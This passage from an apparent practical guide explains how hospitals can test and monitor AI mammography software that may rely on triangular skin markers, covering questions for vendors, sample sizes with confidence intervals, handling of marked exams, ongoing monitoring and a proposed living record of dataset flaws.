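- cancers that radiologists had detected
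- cancers that radiologists had missed
- cancer-free exams of women who had not had breast-conserving treatment
- cancer-free exams of women who had

The software put 73% of the detected cancers in its highest risk category and another 19% in the middle one. The manufacturer's benchmark was to put more than 90% at "elevated risk". The software met this benchmark if "elevated risk" includes both categories, but not if it means only the highest. Counting both categories, the software located the cancer correctly in only 80% of the exams. A hospital should therefore define a benchmark exactly before testing, and should check the locations the software marks as well as its scores.

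### Before buying

A hospital can begin by comparing the product's intended use with a list of its exams from the past year. The list should show how many were screening and how many diagnostic, how many women had lumps or implants, and which markers the staff used. If the product is only for screening, the hospital has to make sure its image system doesn't automatically send diagnostic exams to the software. Even with diagnostic exams excluded, some screening exams will still show a triangular skin marker.

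The hospital should then ask the manufacturer:

- How many exams with a triangle were in the test set, with and without cancer?
- What were the sensitivity and specificity on those exams, at the threshold the hospital will use?
- Did the tests include the hospital's own marker shapes, on both 2D and tomosynthesis images?
- Does the software detect or mask skin markers before it calculates a score?
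- Has the manufacturer compared scores for the same image with and without a marker?

A general assurance that performance was consistent across subgroups doesn't answer these questions unless marked exams were one of the subgroups. If the manufacturer has no results, the hospital can make a test on its own exams a condition of the purchase.

### How many marked exams a local test needs

A local test should concentrate on marked exams without cancer, where reliance on triangles causes false alarms. The hospital can find marked exams through intake forms that record a lump, or by running a marker detector on its archive. Schueppert and colleagues have released one, but they developed it on Emory's images, so staff would need to check its results by eye. They would also need to check EMBED's terms of use. The hospital should choose exams with at least a year of follow-up to confirm that they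 were cancer-free.

The number required depends on how precisely the hospital wants to know the specificity. If the software correctly leaves a share p of n marked cancer-free exams unflagged, the 95% confidence interval extends on either side of p by roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Marked cancer-free exams | Interval if specificity is 60% | Interval if specificity is 80% |
|---|---|---|
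| 50 | 46% to 74% | 69% to 91% |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 72% to 88% |
| 200 | 53% to 67% | 74% to 86% |
| 400 | 55% to 65% | 76% to 84% |

Suppose specificity on unmarked exams is 90%. Fifty marked exams are enough to establish a drop to 60%, because the whole confidence interval lies far below 90%, but not a drop to 80%, because that interval extends to 91%.

A hospital also has to decide in advance what it will accept. For example, it might require a specificity of at least 80% on marked exams, with the whole confidence interval above that limit. If the software leaves 170 of 200 cancer-free marked exams unflagged, its specificity is 85% with a margin of 5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 80% to 90% and the software just passes. If it leaves 85 of 100 unflagged, the specificity is the same but the interval starts at 78%, and the software fails. Around 200 marked cancer-free exams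 is therefore a reasonable target. Hologic's margin was similar even though it tested 348 cancer-free women with implants, because the margin is wider when specificity is closer to 50%.

The example hospital has 280 such exams a year, so it could collect 200 from about nine months of its archive. A hospital with 2,000 exams a year in total would need more than three years, and might do better to pool its exams with those of other hospitals that use the same marking protocol. Each woman should count only once.

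Sensitivity is much harder to measure because the example hospital has only 20 marked cancers a year. If the software flagged 16 of them, the interval would run from about 62% to 98%. Staff can still review each missed cancer individually, and they should include palpable cancers without a triangle, since a marker-dependent classifier is most likely to miss these.

Software can also miss cancers for reasons unrelated to markers. In *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis*, Hall (2025) reports a study in which another version of Lunit's product missed 154 of 1,097 invasive cancers (14%). The researchers judged 62% of the missed cancers to be actionable, and 59% of those were in women with dense breasts. Anyone running a local comparison should therefore account for breast density before attributing a missed cancer to the absence of a marker.

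### What to do with marked exams

If the software passes the local test, using one threshold for every exam is simplest because it requires no marker detector and no change to the radiologists' routine. A separate, higher threshold for marked exams could offset inflated scores, but the hospital would have to recalculate it whenever marking practice changed. The hospital would also need many marked exams with cancer to check that the new threshold was safe.

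If the results are poor or missing, the hospital can send marked exams to human readers regardless of the score. In the example, this affects 300 of 10,000 exams (3%), so a programme that uses software to reduce reading work would keep most of that reduction. The software could still highlight suspicious areas, but the hospital would not use its score to decide whether to recall a woman or how many radiologists should read her exam.

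Lunit's product is for use after the radiologist's initial reading, whereas radiologists may consult Transpara before, during or after theirs. For marked exams, the hospital can require radiologists to record an opinion before they see the software's output, which reduces the risk that they treat the output as confirmation of the lump.

The strictest option is to withhold the score for any exam with a triangle. This removes the risk of false confirmation, but the woman loses any help the software could give with other findings, such as calcium specks in the opposite breast. It makes the most sense when the software has clearly failed on marked exams, or when the exam falls outside the software's intended use. Software that scores each breast separately could withhold only the score for the marked breast.

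Both alternatives depend on finding the marked exams reliably. A detector that missed 2% of triangles would let through about 6 of the 300. A tick box on the intake form provides a second check and also covers women with lumps that staff marked with another shape or did not mark.

If a screening service doesn't have the classifier's results broken down by skin marker, the best default is to send exams with markers to human readers. This adds little work, and women with lumps need a radiologist's attention in any case.

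### Monitoring after introduction

A local test is valid only while the hospital keeps marking lumps in the same way. The easiest way to check this is to count the exams with a triangle each month. The example hospital should expect about 25, and because such counts vary by roughly their square root, here 5, most months would fall between 15 and 35. The count would drop to almost zero in the first month if staff switched to pellets, and rise to about 75 if they also began to mark vaguer areas of concern. In either case, the hospital should find out what changed and repeat the local test.

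The share of marked exams that the software flags is also worth recording, preferably over three or six months, because 25 exams a month are too few for a reliable percentage. The hospital should compare it with the share for unmarked exams. A rise in both suggests a general change, such as a new scanner, while a rise only among marked exams suggests a change in the markers or in the women who receive them.

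A clinic should retest the classifier, without waiting for the counts, when it changes sticker brands, revises its marking protocol, upgrades a scanner, merges with another clinic or installs a new version of the software. US facilities already have to follow up positive mammograms and compare them with biopsy results. If they add the marker's shape and the software's score to those records, they can also calculate sensitivity and specificity on marked exams each year.

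### A shared record of flaws in datasets

Local monitoring can reveal a problem at one hospital, but developers elsewhere may never hear of it. Users of public datasets may likewise never hear of flaws that others have found in them. For example, someone who downloads only EMBED's original data may not know that Schueppert and colleagues' marker labels exist.

*In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) proposes a living review, a record that researchers keep updating after publication. It would cover shortcuts, label errors and additional annotations that come to light after a dataset's release. The paper gives the example of CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays whose creators first published it without the recommended documentation. Some of them later helped write that documentation, but the original dataset still doesn't link to it.

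The proposal has three parts. A main paper would give an overview and be updated regularly. Smaller teams would publish citable documents about individual datasets, each with a permanent identifier. A database would link each dataset to later work and record how the two are related, for example whether a paper only uses the dataset or adds new labels to it. For EMBED, an entry could link the original data to the marker labels, the counts by BI-RADS category and the editing experiments by Rasal and colleagues.

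The record would also classify shortcuts by origin, so that researchers could learn from similar problems in other fields. The proposed scheme separates patient-level factors, such as age or breast density, from environment-level factors, such as chest drains, pen marks and scanner settings. A triangular skin marker would presumably be environment-level, although the lump beneath it is patient-level.

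Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also suggest comparing a classifier with a simple model that predicts the label from metadata alone, to show how much the images add. In EMBED, such a model could use the exam type, the woman's age and the marker tags. If an image classifier did only slightly better, it may have learned little from the tissue.

So far the project is a demonstration with 16 datasets and 24 related pieces of work, limited to skin lesions and chest X-rays. It has no procedure for checking whether contributions are accurate, and it depends on volunteers to keep it current. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and the difficulty of making researchers aware of the record.

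Hospitals could use such a record only if they knew which datasets a product's developer had used. The overview of Saige-Dx 3.1.0 lists nine development datasets, with 316,166 studies from 141,768 patients, but doesn't name them. A buyer can ask the manufacturer to name any public datasets among them, then look up their known flaws.
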